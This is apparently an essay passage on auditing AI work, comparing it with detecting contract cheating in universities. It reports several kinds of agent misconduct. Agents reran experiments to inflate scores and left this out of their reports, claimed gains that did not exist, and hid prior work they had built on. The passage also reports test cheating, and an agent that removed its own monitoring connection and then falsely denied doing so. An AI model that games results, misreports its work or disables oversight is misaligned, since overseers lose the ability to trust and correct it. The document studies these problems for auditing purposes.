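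The method costs less than 16 cents in API charges per audit, but it needs a full copy of the advertised model. Customers can download Qwen for this purpose but not Claude or GPT-6, so for those models they have to rely on weaker comparisons or on the provider.

Providers could supply better evidence of provenance, comparable to a student's drafts or writing logs. Some APIs return log probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each word in its output. Cai and colleagues found these much more revealing than the text, though they vary slightly between computers and are useful only if the auditor has a copy of the model for comparison. Providers could also run the model in a sealed part of the processor that produces a signed statement of what it is running. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced the computer's total output by less than 3%. The customer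 then has to trust the chip manufacturer instead of the provider, and the provider has to agree to install the system.

### What agents report and what their logs show

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, often finish by writing a report on what they did. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI checked such reports. Epoch asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a new way of training language models. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with SDPO, a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

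Sol achieved at most 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch allowed for its slower training and excluded gains from outside the task's scope. Fable's method did not improve performance, although Fable reported that it did. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score. Fable mentioned the reruns in its report only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol left them out of its report. Both had noted in the transcripts of their reasoning and actions that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable wrote that its own were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model).

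Suppose a method has no average effect on a score, but individual runs vary with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will then show a gain of about 1.5 points on average. An auditor who repeats the experiment with a fixed number of new runs and averages them all will get a result close to zero.

Rerunning the experiment tests whether the method works, but the auditor needs the log to find out how many attempts the agent made and where its idea came from. Owen and Bye report that both models barely acknowledged existing work, even where their own reasoning showed that they had built on it. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, got the highest score by partly recreating SDPO. Its account didn't mention SDPO, although it had searched for that name in the code Epoch gave it. Owen and Bye say that the reports of Sol and Fable "weren't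 directly untrue"; the problem was their omissions, which a comparison of wording could not have found.

Logs can also change the meaning of a test score. NIST, the American standards institute, found that OpenAI's o3 had looked up a newer version of a program it was supposed to repair and read how someone else had fixed the fault. The repair might be good, but it does not show that o3 could have worked it out. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found that the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

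Reading logs and repeating experiments takes expert time. Owen and Bye argue that AI research is worth less to people if they have to check every result carefully. Tasks with a clear measure of success are also the easiest to check. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that most tests of AI systems as researchers use only such tasks, whereas much real research has no score that an auditor could recalculate.

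### Where the parallel with contract cheating ends

Auditors of AI systems have some advantages over universities. They can send a model 200 questions in an afternoon, while a university can't ask a student to write the same essay that many times. They can also record every command an agent runs without the intrusion of monitoring a student's private drafts, although the logs may contain users' personal information. If auditors control the computer the agent runs on, they can start recording before the work begins.

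Questioning is less useful with an AI than with a person, because an examiner relies on people knowing their own work better than somebody else's. A capable language model can clearly explain a proof it has just read for the first time, so a good explanation is weak evidence that the model produced the proof. An agent may also have no memory of earlier work beyond the files and notes it can still open, in which case it has to construct a new explanation, which may sound right without describing how the work was done.

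An agent can also deny what it did. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an OpenAI agent moving a program removed the part that connected the program to a monitoring system, then falsely told its user that it had not. The agent ran on GPT-6 Astra, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI says the behaviour may have been "benign" over-persistence, but has no satisfying explanation.

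The student who bought four paragraphs of her essay also denied it at first. A panel can weigh a student's denial against what it knows of people who are frightened, forgetful or dishonest. Auditors have much less to go on with an agent, since even the developer can't yet say why this one gave a false answer. But they can find out what happened without knowing why, by checking whether the program still contains the connection.

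Checking AI output may also serve a different purpose from checking student essays. A degree certifies a person's ability, so even a flawless essay by somebody else is no evidence of it. A company that asks an AI system to repair a program mostly wants the program to work. But authorship matters when the company is paying for a particular model, or when a researcher wants to know what that model can do.

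Computer-checked proofs are the clearest case of work that a reader can verify without knowing who did it. The author writes each step in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The program applies the same test to a proof by a student, a hired mathematician or an AI model. It doesn't require drafts, an interview or a writing sample, and it rejects an invalid step however persuasive the accompanying explanation is.

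The result applies only to the theorem as written in the formal language, so a person still has to check that the theorem means what they think it means. In Lean, for instance, subtracting five from three as natural numbers gives zero, because natural numbers can't be negative. A theorem that uses such a subtraction may be correctly proved and still not mean what a reader would expect. The check also doesn't show whether the idea is new or whether the named author understands it. An AI model could have reworked a proof published years ago, and finding that out would take an expert who knew the earlier paper or a search that could match the two proofs.
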